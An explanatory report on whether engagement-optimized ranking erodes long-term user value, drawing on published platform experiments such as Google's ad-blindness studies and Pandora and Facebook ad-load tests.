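# Does short-term engagement optimization erode long-term user value? The evidence from platforms

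## How platforms choose what to show, and the claim that they correct themselves

Engagement optimization means choosing what an online platform shows each person by predicting how that person will act on it. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or spending time watching. Most large social media and video platforms rank content mainly this way. They tune the ranking with short experiments, but a change can affect users differently over a year than it does in two weeks.

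Critics of short-term engagement optimization argue that it slowly erodes user value, meaning how good a product is for its users by their own considered judgment. Defenders reply that a company that makes its product worse will lose by it, notice, and change course. Both sides cite the same evidence, a modest number of long experiments that platforms ran on their own users, mostly before 2025. Interpreting those experiments requires some knowledge of how ranking works, how companies test changes to it, and what they mean by "long term."

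### Ranking a feed

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the published code of the social network X (formerly Twitter) and describes four stages in building its main feed. Candidate sourcing gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts the user doesn't. Ranking gives each post a score. Filtering runs both before and after scoring, and removes old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts marked as unsafe. Finally, mixing combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

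Engagement comes in at the ranking stage. For every candidate post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions for its current system, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. The models learn from records of past behavior. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarizes their logic as predicting a user's engagement with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. This predicts any single person's behavior only weakly. According to the essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

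A weighted sum turns the probabilities into one score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The platform orders the feed from highest score to lowest. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

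In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for ranking posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted at the time. The formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a one-point increase in the predicted percentage chance of a reply counted as much as a 27-point increase in that of a like. Li and Gao report that X had lowered the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

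An invented example shows what such a change can do. Suppose only these three actions count, the weights for retweets and likes stay the same, and the model makes the following predictions for one user.

| Post | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative question | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| News report | 2% | 8% | 16% | 0.430 | 0.260 |
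| Photograph of a dog | 1% | 5% | 40% | 0.385 | 0.300 |

The provocative question scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.575 under the old reply weight and leads the feed. Under the new reply weight, it drops to the bottom and the dog post rises to the top, even though the posts, the user and the predictions haven't changed.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop between academics and staff from seven large platforms. It describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions, to which the full version often adds hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Many of these are quality scores, such as an estimate that an item is spam or clickbait. X gives negative weights to predicted blocks, mutes and reports. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an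 earlier analysis for the statement that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Outsiders can't easily tell how much the extra terms matter on a given day. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running code of X's 2025 system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the public release.

Companies rank posts by engagement because it gives them feedback on every post, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A company may want advertising revenue or contented users, but those goals don help software choose between two posts for one person, because no one can trace the effect of that choice on next year's revenue. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and that the company optimizes in place of the one that matters.

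Engagement is also a fairly good proxy for some purposes. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent less time on the platform and returned less often. In experiments during 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These tests compared a chronological feed with the full production ranking, which also includes quality terms, so the differences cannot be attributed to engagement prediction alone.

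### Tests, launches and holdouts

Engineers constantly propose changes to weights, models and page layouts, and companies choose among them largely by experiment. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to two or more versions of the product. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Analysts compare the groups on clicks, time spent, visits, revenue and whatever else the company tracks, and managers then decide whether to launch the new version to everyone or drop it.

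*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and well over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and in one survey of 13 organizations, most lasted two weeks or less. The participants agreed that their companies care most about outcomes over quarters and years, but that running every test for that long is infeasible. So companies measure a change's short-run effect, during a normal experiment, and extrapolate to its long-run effect, after users have adjusted to it. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users six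 months later. Managers also weigh benefits and drawbacks that no metric captures, so the forecast alone does not decide whether a change launches.

Extrapolating from short-run results can get the size or the direction of the long-run effect wrong. The more relevant error here is in direction, where a short-run gain becomes a long-run loss or vice versa. An ordinary A/B test cannot reveal a reversal that develops after the test ends, because the comparison group also receives the new version at launch, leaving no group to compare against.

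A holdout solves this by keeping a random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved on. The company can then measure the difference six months or two years later. A holdout can withhold a single feature or everything a team built in half a year, though the broader kind shows only the combined effect of the changes, not which one was responsible. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a policy report from March 2025, argues that platforms should have to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months and publish the aggregate results. It notes that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which gives those teams little reason to wait.

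### What it means to maximize a metric

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which such a statement could be true.

| Level | Where the metric does its work | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | Targets for the whole company or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to content that breaks the rules |
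| Team goal ("holdback objective") | A team's results over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | The decision on one feature after one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | The score of each item for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

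A company can maximize different things at different levels. Its executives may track daily active users while its ranking formula adds up predicted clicks, on the assumption that people return to a feed they click on. When that assumption is wrong, the formula can maximize predicted clicks and still reduce the number of daily active users.

Platforms often want the ranking weights that maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them. Experiments large and long enough to detect an effect on retention can test only a small subset of the possible weights. Statistical analysis of existing records is more precise, but it confuses the effect of the ranking with prior differences among users. For example, someone with a lot of free time will both click more and return more.

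### Four things that go by the name of long-term value

Even a company that aimed for long-term value would have to define it. People who discuss platforms use the term to mean at least four things.

Long-term revenue is what a company earns from its users over months or years. When a service is funded by advertising, its revenue depends on users' attention. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these metrics measure the attention companies can sell, and that feeds therefore serve advertisers first and users second.

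Retention is whether users keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by counting daily or monthly active users. It is better evidence than revenue of how much users value a platform, because returning is a choice. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends and customers are only on that platform.

Reported satisfaction is what users say when the company asks them about the product as a whole or about one item, such as by asking for a star rating after a video. Questions about the whole product are a poor guide for product decisions. Cunningham and colleagues found that platforms agree that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect reliably.

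Considered preference is what users would want from the product after thinking it over, and it comes closest to user value as defined above. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls for designs that focus on "what people prefer or aspire to over the long term", and says that identifying these preferences requires data other than engagement, such as surveys and stated preferences.

These four often move together, but not always. A search engine that finds what people are looking for will probably do well on all of them. But a man who opens an app forty times a day and wishes he did not is good for revenue and excellent for retention. A woman who finishes a language course and deletes the app got what she wanted, but the company counts her as a lost user. An experiment showing that a change raised "long-term value" therefore means little until the reader knows which of the four the company measured.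 In the published experiments, it was usually retention or revenue.

### The self-correction argument

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once people make it their target. The harder they try to raise the measure, the more they find ways to do so that don't help the goal or that damage it.

Clickbait is the usual example. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the story was valuable to the reader. *Beyond Engagement*, the Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop, says that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks".

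Few people in the industry dispute any of this. The disagreement concerns what happens next. According to the self-correction argument, a company that its own bad proxy metric is harming will notice and replace the metric out of self-interest. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Optimizing the proxy too hard harms users.
2. The harm later shows in something the company cares about, such as retention or revenue.
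3. The company measures that loss and traces it to the proxy.
4. A better target exists, and the company can compute it for millions of items and users.
5. Switching to the better target pays, even after counting the short-run gains the company gives up.

On a hypothetical video site that ranks by clicks, uploaders learn to use misleading thumbnails. Viewers waste time on videos that don't deliver what the thumbnails promised, and some start to visit less. An analyst compares a holdout group with everyone else, sees the gap in visits widen month by month, and finds the cause. The company switches to ranking by minutes watched and accepts a drop in clicks, which then recover as viewers return. YouTube, which moved from clicks to watch time and then to viewer surveys, is the best-known case that people describe in roughly this way. A similar account of advertising rests on Google's experiments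 on ad blindness, in which users learn to look at or click ads less.

The argument needs all five steps. If the harm never shows up in a metric that executives watch, or shows up but no one runs the experiment that would reveal the cause, self-interest cannot lead the company to correct it. The steps also need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can show that a ranking change reduced retention, but only the company's later conduct can show whether switching was worth it to the company. Even a company that changes its target may have done so for reasons other than the one the argument gives. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms also care about quality because of ethical conviction and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press.

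The same argument comes up outside the industry, in the dispute over whether powerful AI systems with imperfect objectives would lead to disaster. Those who fear they would argue that a capable optimizer will sacrifice whatever its designers left out of the objective. Doubters reply that designers can revise the objective when bad effects appear, and they cite social media as an example. In an online debate in 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier and had since dropped time spent as a criterion too. He saw this as the ordinary way institutions work, with people adjusting incentives as side effects emerge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew the opposite lesson, because a company full of capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. He also doubted that anyone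 could assess the harm when a system damages people's preferences and beliefs. Feeds matter in this dispute because they are a rare case in which large-scale optimization toward an imperfect objective has run for years and experiments have recorded some of the results.

Russell's doubt raises the hardest case for the argument, preference degradation, which is a lasting change in what users want that they would not endorse on reflection. Suppose that years of watching short, angry clips leave someone with a taste for them and no patience for the long articles he used to enjoy. He clicks on the clips, returns every day, and gives them five stars when a survey asks. Engagement, retention and reported satisfaction all depend on what he wants now, which the product has changed. The video site was warned of its problem when annoyed viewers left, but this user isn't annoyed, so the company gets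 no such warning. A long holdout might show that users of the old version had kept different tastes, but it could not establish which group's tastes were better, and a company watching its retention figures would see no reason to ask.

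## Google's experiments on how ads change users' behavior

One of the best-documented measurements of a long-run effect comes from ads on Google's search engine. Google earns money when people click the ads on its results pages, so it can raise revenue immediately by showing more of them. But people who keep seeing irrelevant ads may stop looking at ads altogether, which is called ad blindness. The opposite is ad sightedness, in which users learn to look at or click ads more often. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured both and used the results. The three researchers, who worked on search ads at Google, also summarized the study in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015).

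The paper splits revenue into six factors:

Revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

Showing more ads per page, known as a higher ad load, raises the number of ads per search on the first day. Ad blindness then lowers clicks per ad over the following weeks. Annoyed users could also search less or leave, but Hohnhold and colleagues found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on tasks per user, where a task is something a person wants to get done, such as finding a plumber, and can take several searches. They suspected that Google's attention to ad quality explained this, since users in experiments on other sites had learned to use the whole site less.

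### Why a longer test does not isolate learning

Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads for six months and keeps the number of ads the same for a comparison group. By the end, the groups differ in clicks per ad for two reasons. The first, the direct effect, is that the added ads are usually less relevant than the ones already on the page, so the average click rate falls at once, even among people seeing the new page for the first time. The second is whatever the users have learned over the six months.

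Subtracting the difference in the first week from the difference in the last isolates the learning only if the direct effect stays constant, and over six months it doesn't. People search for different things in December than in July, and engineers keep changing other parts of the ad system. If the extra ads lower clicks per ad by 10% in October and 12% in December for seasonal reasons alone, an analyst can't distinguish the additional two points from ad blindness.

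Hohnhold and colleagues report that learning is often much smaller than the direct effect, so even slight drift in the direct effect can hide it. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for the drift with a statistical model, because too many things could cause it and no one could predict which would interact with the change being tested. Even if a model had seemed to work, managers would have had little reason to base a large business decision on its assumptions.

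A long holdout also doesn't show how much of the total difference is learning, though the total may be all a company needs to judge one change. Separating learning from the direct effect matters for forecasting. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019), a statistics paper that builds on Google's work, argues that behavioral theory can support extrapolating users' gradual adjustment into the future, but that extrapolating the direct effect is hard to justify.

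### The post-period design

Google's first solution was to add a stretch at the end of the experiment during which both groups see the same thing. The design has three stages:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the same ads. Any difference between them would reveal a fault in the random assignment.
2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group sees the new ad load and the other sees the old one.
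3. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads again.

During the post-period, both groups see the same pages, so there is no direct effect. In a hypothetical experiment, the group that spent three months with extra ads now clicks on 1.9% of ads, while the comparison group clicks on 2.0% of the same ads. The earlier exposure must have caused this gap, which means users have learned to click 5% less.

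Hohnhold and colleagues found that post-periods gave reliable and repeatable measurements for many kinds of changes to search ads. However, analysts can't measure users' learning until the treatment period ends, and they can't tell whether it has leveled off or is still growing. Users can also readjust to the normal ads during the post-period, so a long one can understate how much they had learned.

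### The cookie-cookie-day design

The second design measures learning while it happens. Its name comes from the cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser so that it can recognize the browser later. Google treated each cookie as one user. It then compared two groups, both of which saw the new ad load on the day of measurement:

- The long-exposed group consists of the same cookies throughout the experiment, and they see the new ad load every day.
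- The fresh group consists of cookies that the software draws at random each day from a large pool. They see the new ad load that day and the old one on almost every other day.

On day 40, for example, a person in the long-exposed group has seen the extra ads for almost six weeks, while a person in the fresh group is probably seeing them for the first time. Both see the same kind of page on the same date, so the season and any other changes to the ad system affect them equally.

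To see why this works, let bₜ be the click rate that users of the old version would have on day t, dₜ the direct effect of the new ad load on that day, and Lₜ what users have learned after t days of exposure.

- Long-exposed group: bₜ + dₜ + Lₜ
- Fresh group: bₜ + dₜ
- Difference: Lₜ

The direct effect cancels out even if it changes from day to day.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, note that Google's design requires significant changes to a company's testing system and a large pool of users at the start. Microsoft typically runs more than 1,000 experiments a month, so they proposed a method that works on the records of an ordinary A/B test. It takes the change in the treated group since the first day and subtracts the change in the control group over the same time. In the notation above, the result is Lₜ + (dₜ − d₀), where d₀ is the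 direct effect on the first day. The method therefore counts drift in the direct effect as learning, which Google's design avoids. Sadeghi and colleagues think this drift is rarely large enough to matter in practice, and their method detects learning with smaller samples.

Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a test unrelated to ads. On the Microsoft News homepage, Microsoft replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. They believe that people had kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the test early to spare its users.

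### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues used the cookie-cookie-day comparison to follow ten changes to Google's ad system, which varied the ad load and the way the system ranked ads. In each case, the click rate moved toward a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described the movement reasonably well. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write it as

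f(t) = γ + αe^(−βt)

Here t is the time since users first saw the change, γ is the level at which learning settles, α is the difference from that level at the start, and β is the learning rate. Users have learned nothing at the start, so α equals −γ and the formula becomes f(t) = γ(1 − e^(−βt)). A negative γ means ad blindness and a positive one means ad sightedness.

The learning rate, β, determines how much of the eventual effect a test of a given length can detect. Users do half of their learning within 0.69/β days. If β were 1/60 per day, to pick a value for illustration, that would take 42 days. A two-week test would capture about 21% of the learning and a three-month test about 78%.

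The ten changes led to different final levels, but a common learning rate, β, fitted all of them. An analyst who knows β can therefore forecast the final level by scaling up a measurement from the first weeks. The scaling also magnifies errors. With β at 1/60, an error of one percentage point after two weeks becomes almost five points in the forecast. The effects can also take until well after the experiment ends to reach their final level. Sigerson and colleagues quote the Google paper's statement that in tests of mobile ad load, the learned effects "still increased, even after many weeks of treatment".

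The curve shows the group's average, so it would look just as smooth if each person suddenly started ignoring ads, but on different days.

### An ad increase that pays at first

A change that raises revenue in a test can lose money after launch, as this example with invented numbers shows. A search engine shows 10 million ads a day. Users click on 2% of them, and advertisers pay $0.50 per click, so daily revenue is $100,000. The company then shows 20% more ads, or 12 million a day. The additional ads are less relevant, so the average click rate immediately drops to 1.8%. Daily revenue is now 12 million × 0.018 × $0.50 = $108,000, an increase of 8%.

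Users then learn to pay less attention to the ads, at a rate β of 1/60 per day, and in the long run clicks per ad fall by another 12%. The number of searches and the price per click stay the same.

| Days since the increase | Clicks per ad | Daily revenue | Change in daily revenue | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80% | $108,000 | +$8,000 | $0 |
| 14 | 1.76% | $105,300 | +$5,300 | +$92,000 |
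| 58 | 1.67% | $100,000 | $0 | +$194,000 |
| 90 | 1.63% | $97,900 | −$2,100 | +$158,000 |
| 142 | 1.60% | $96,300 | −$3,700 | $0 |
| 365 | 1.58% | $95,100 | −$4,900 | −$1,035,000 |

A two-week A/B test would show an average gain of $6,600 a day, and the company would probably launch the change. Daily revenue would fall back to its old level after 58 days, and by day 142 the later losses would cancel out the early gains. After a year, the company would have lost about $1 million overall.

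An analyst could have detected the decline during those first two weeks with a cookie-cookie-day comparison. On day 14, the fresh group clicks on 1.80% of ads and the long-exposed group on 1.755%, or 2.5% less. Since users have done 21% of their learning by then, the analyst can forecast an eventual fall of about 12% in the click rate.

An immediate gain of 8% from additional ads turns into a loss only if learning eventually lowers clicks per ad by more than 7.4%. If clicks per ad fell by less than that, the additional ads would remain profitable indefinitely, however much people disliked them.

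### What made users ignore ads

According to the abstract of the Google paper, the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked drove both blindness and sightedness. The researchers measured quality by ad relevance, which is how well an ad matches what the person was searching for, and landing-page quality, which is how good the page behind the ad is. Adding more ads tends to cause blindness because a search engine that already shows its best ads has to fill the new slots with worse ones.

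Landing-page quality is the more troublesome of the two for a company that optimizes clicks. People click before they see the page, so a misleading ad can earn the same click and payment as an honest one. A disappointing page affects only their later clicks, many of them on other companies' ads. A later Google post on search ads and the importance of landing page navigation describes a model that predicts when an ad will take people somewhere they did not expect.

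Because quality mattered so much, Hohnhold and colleagues could build a model that forecasts learning from quality measurements taken during a short test. A short-term measure used in place of a long-term effect is called a surrogate. Google made the forecast part of the score it used to judge changes to its ad system, so a change could score lower after a two-week test because of the ad blindness it was likely to cause later.

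The researchers had very little data to build the model with. Each data point was a separate long-term study, usually with about three months of treatment, and they note how odd it is to have "extremely small data at Google". A complicated model could match all the studies by luck and then fail on the next change. The usual safeguard, fitting the model to some studies and testing it on the rest, was less reliable here because several studies had tried similar changes. A model could pass by predicting the results of a study nearly identical to one it had been fitted to. The researchers therefore favored simple models that people could interpret. They also left out changes to the page's design, which they found much harder to predict.

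### Whether cookies could explain the results

Cookies don't correspond one-to-one with people, because people clear them and many use both a phone and a laptop. The cookies that survive for three months may belong to unusual users, so a difference between long-exposed and fresh cookies might have reflected who was in each group rather than an effect of the ads.

Hohnhold and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a fault in the cookies explains the results. They ran negative controls, comparisons in which no learning should appear. They also looked for a dose-response relationship, in which bigger changes to the ads produce more learning. Finally, ad quality predicted the results, and there is no obvious reason why it should predict a fault in the cookies. The last point is the most persuasive, though it rests on the same small set of studies.

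Another problem with cookies would make the measured effects too small. Someone whose laptop is in the long-exposed group may still see the old ad load on a phone, and so learns less than the experiment assumes. Facebook (2016) found that cookie-based tests of advertising campaigns underestimated the true effects by a factor of about three. Those tests had the same kind of dilution, but they measured how well campaigns worked, so the factor does not apply to ad blindness.

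### The 2011 change to the ad auction

Google put the findings to use in the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order. A simple auction of this type ranks ads by the payment the search engine can expect, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose that one airline bids $2.00 per click and another bids $1.80, and that users would click on either ad 5% of the time. Showing the first ad earns 10 cents on average and showing the second earns 9 cents, so the first one wins. Now suppose that the first airline's page is so frustrating that each showing of its ad costs the search engine 2 cents in future clicks. Counting that cost, the first ad is worth 8 cents and the second one wins. (These numbers are invented too.)

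Hohnhold and colleagues report that in 2011 Google changed its ad ranking function to account for the long-term impact of showing each ad. The new function gave more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. Long-term studies motivated the change and were used to evaluate it. Without this change, an advertiser with a bad landing page benefits from its clicks, while Google and all the other advertisers are harmed when users learn to ignore ads.

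### The cut in mobile ads

The other application was larger. In 2013 Google tested different ad loads on phones and found strong learned effects. Over two years, it reduced the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% and made similar changes on some other websites that showed its ads.

Google reduced the ad load in several launches. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017), an essay about testing ads on a personal website, quotes the paper's description of one launch. Google switched a further 10% of traffic to the lower ad load each week for ten weeks and kept a holdout on the old one. Clicks per ad rose immediately in each tenth, because the remaining ads were better on average, and then continued to climb. In any given week, users who had switched earlier clicked more than those who had switched later because of ad sightedness, since both groups saw the same ad load.

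The largest increase in clicks per ad was about 20%. Gwern points out that this is far too small to offset the cut by itself, since half as many ads with 20% more clicks each produce only 60% as many clicks. Gwern reasons that if revenue held steady, people must have searched roughly 50–70% more. That estimate is a guess, and probably much too high, because the 20% comes from a single launch while the 50% reduction took several. It also assumes a constant price per click, although advertisers may pay more when they compete for fewer places.

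### Whether the cut made money

Later accounts often say that Google earned more by showing fewer ads. The December 2022 blog post *Focus on the Long-term* states that "Google makes more money in the long-term" by reducing advertising, and concludes that most websites show more ads than would maximize their long-term profits.

The researchers' own statements also suggest this, but more cautiously. They write in their paper that they had estimated that the long-run change in revenue "would be a net positive", which is a forecast, and their blog post briefly mentions a positive business impact. The claim that Google earned more from the cut rests on these two statements, neither of which includes a revenue figure. For the internet in general, the researchers suggest only that a focus on user satisfaction could help reduce ad load with a neutral or even positive long-run impact on business.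 The 2022 post treats Google's gain as a measured result. It also wrongly says the study found that more ads reduce retention, when the study found no significant learned effect on the number of users.

The last step of the self-correction argument is that switching to the better target is profitable, so it matters whether the cut made Google money or only broke even. A clear profit would mean that self-interest alone could explain Google's decision, and the researchers' statements favor that reading. If Google only broke even, its managers accepted lower revenue at first in return for about the same revenue later, and they probably had another reason for the cut, such as improving the user experience. Without revenue figures, outsiders can't rule out that Google only broke even.

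Google was also unusually well placed to notice the problem. Advertisers pay it for clicks, so it lost revenue when users stopped clicking. Few of the other harms that critics attribute to platforms reduce revenue so directly.

### Clicking and well-being

The experiments measured how willing people were to click on ads, which is weak evidence of whether those people were better off. Ad blindness is a loss for Google, but it may be a sensible habit for users, who save time by skipping a part of the page that is rarely useful. Ad sightedness can mean that the ads have become helpful, or that more people are buying things they will regret. The passage that Gwern quotes mentions "dramatic gains in user experience metrics" after the mobile cut, which suggests that people found the pages better. But these metrics are also proxies, and no one asked users for their considered judgment of the product.

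Clicks per ad also leave out people who have stopped using the service. Simionato and colleagues at Huawei show the problem by simulating a streaming service that adds ads between videos. They started with two weeks of click records for 41,768 users and added two artificial effects, an early rise in clicks that fades and a higher rate of users leaving. In the first week, the ads raised their measure of clicks by 0.32, and the long-run effect among the remaining users was close to zero, at 0.02. But the expected total of all future clicks fell by 0.70 because fewer users remained. The researchers chose the rate of leaving themselves, so the simulation shows only that the method can miss such a loss. This is less of a concern in Google's case because it found no significant effect on user numbers.

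Users in these experiments mostly learned what to expect from ads. Someone who has clicked on several bad ads concludes that the next one will probably be bad too, and may well be right. That person still wants the same things from a search engine. In preference degradation, by contrast, the product changes what the person wants. A post-period could in principle detect such a change, because two groups with different tastes would behave differently even when they saw identical pages. But the difference in behavior alone could not show whether their tastes or their expectations had changed.

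## What ad experiments at other companies found

Google's experiments support two claims. The first is that users react to extra ads more strongly over months than a short test shows. The second is that this reaction can be strong enough for a company to earn as much from fewer ads. Experiments on an internet radio service, social networks and another search engine confirm the first claim for some services but offer much less support for the second.

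### Reactions that take months to appear

Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays audio ads to people who listen for free and sells an ad-free subscription. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly divided almost 35 million Pandora listeners into nine groups with different ad loads. The highest group heard more than twice as many ads as the lowest. The experiment ran between June 2014 and April 2016, according to its public registration, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising* (Reiley, 2018). Pandora kept listeners in the same groups for 21 months. Over that time, ad load affected listening three times as much as a month-long test would have indicated.

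Like ad blindness, a slow fall in listening can turn an early gain into a loss. Suppose Pandora plays 10% more ads per hour and listening falls by 4% in the first month. It then plays about 6% more ads in total. If the fall in listening later grows to 12%, it plays about 3% fewer ads than before the change. Whether anything like this happened depends on how much listening fell in the first month, because a very small fall would still be small after tripling.

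A second Pandora experiment varied the number of ads per hour for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on subscriptions stabilized in less than six months. A likely reason is that people subscribe in a single decision but drift away from a radio service gradually. A company that tracked only subscriptions would conclude too early that listeners had finished adjusting.

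Results look different at LinkedIn, where Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied how densely ads appeared in the feeds of randomly chosen groups of members, while relevance models kept ad quality constant (*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*). In the first three months of data, the long-term effect was much smaller than the short-term one, and members reacted differently depending on how active they were.

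If "long-term" here means only what members had learned, the finding agrees with Google's, because learning at Google was often much smaller than the direct effect. If it means the total effect, members were getting used to the ads. Under either reading, the reaction did not triple as it did on Pandora. Three months may have been too short, and holding ad quality constant removed the main cause of learning that Google had identified. One of the researchers withdrew the paper in May 2019, saying it needed more polish, so it deserves less weight than the other studies.

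Facebook users showed a delayed reaction when researchers changed the relevance of their ads but not the number. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in 2024 and had them install a browser extension. For 538 of them, the extension replaced many of the ads Facebook had selected with ads originally shown to other people. A comparison group of 445 went through the same technical procedure but kept their own ads.

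People shown the mismatched ads soon clicked on far fewer of them, but over the first six weeks they spent about as much time on Facebook as before. Over the full 19 weeks, they spent 13% less time on the site, a drop of 1.7 minutes a day. The researchers suggest that users gradually lowered their expectations of Facebook as they kept seeing irrelevant ads. Google's users had learned from bad ads similarly, but they responded by ignoring ads rather than using the search engine less.

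### Facebook with few ads or none

Hiding most ads on Facebook had a smaller effect than making them irrelevant. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this for another 413 participants, which cut the ad share of what they saw by 82%, from about 14% to under 2%. Their time on Facebook rose by 6%, or 0.65 minutes a day. This increase was not distinguishable from chance in the main analysis, but there was a clear increase in analyses that limited the influence of unusually heavy users. The effect did not grow over 19 weeks.

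Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in ad load. Here it was 0.07 in the main analysis and 0.16 in one of the alternatives, both low. Two features of the study may have made these estimates too low. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants who also used Facebook on a phone would still have seen ads there. The researchers also recruited people through Facebook ads, which excluded users of ad blockers but favored people who respond to ads.

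A much larger experiment had a similar result. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads for as long as the account exists. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) compared about 2.2 million people in this group with 15.3 million ordinary users in January 2023. The people without ads spent 9% more time on Facebook. In a similar comparison on Instagram, which Meta also owns, the difference was 4%. The elasticities were 0.09 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Many of these users had held their accounts for years, so the figures include most of whatever people learn from long exposure to ads.

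In June 2023 Meta reduced the size of the Facebook group, which created a second experiment. About half of the people it removed began to see the normal number of ads, and the rest saw 39% of that number. Over roughly the next three months, daily time on Facebook fell by 6.9% among people who saw the normal number and by 2.3% among the rest. The full effect appeared within a few weeks.

That is much faster than on Pandora. The 6.9% fall is also close to the long-run gap, since people who had always seen ads spent about 8% less time than people who never had. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure counts only people who logged in on a given day, so it misses visits that people stopped making. Still, if reactions to ads on Facebook tripled after the first month, the two figures should differ by much more.

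Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in an antitrust case while doing some of this research, and they relied on its data. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their own software and were funded by universities and research institutes. The two groups had different methods and interests but found similar elasticities, 0.09 and 0.07, so the result is hard to attribute to Meta's involvement.

### What the ads cost users

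People can spend less time on Facebook without valuing it less, because an ad can shorten a visit either by annoying them or by sending them to a shop they are glad to have found. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues therefore measured how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook for a month. In March and April 2022, they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the no-ads group. Each person could accept or refuse a single offer of between $5 and $100. The researchers carried out a randomly selected subset of the choices, and 113 people left Facebook for a month and collected their money.

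The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for the median user with ads. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ads lowering Facebook's monthly value by $3.06 to raising it by $1.25. Ads may therefore not have lowered its value to the median user at all, and they probably didn't lower it by more than about a tenth. Yet users with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey.

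Goodman and colleagues put the cost of the ads much higher, at about $19 per user over four weeks. They had paid a separate sample of people to use Facebook less, and calculated what payment would have reduced use by as much as the ads did. This method treats all the time lost to ads as a sign of dislike, an assumption Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to avoid. It also produces an average rather than a median, so a minority of very keen users can raise the estimate. The direct offers are better evidence of how ads affect the typical person who still uses Facebook.

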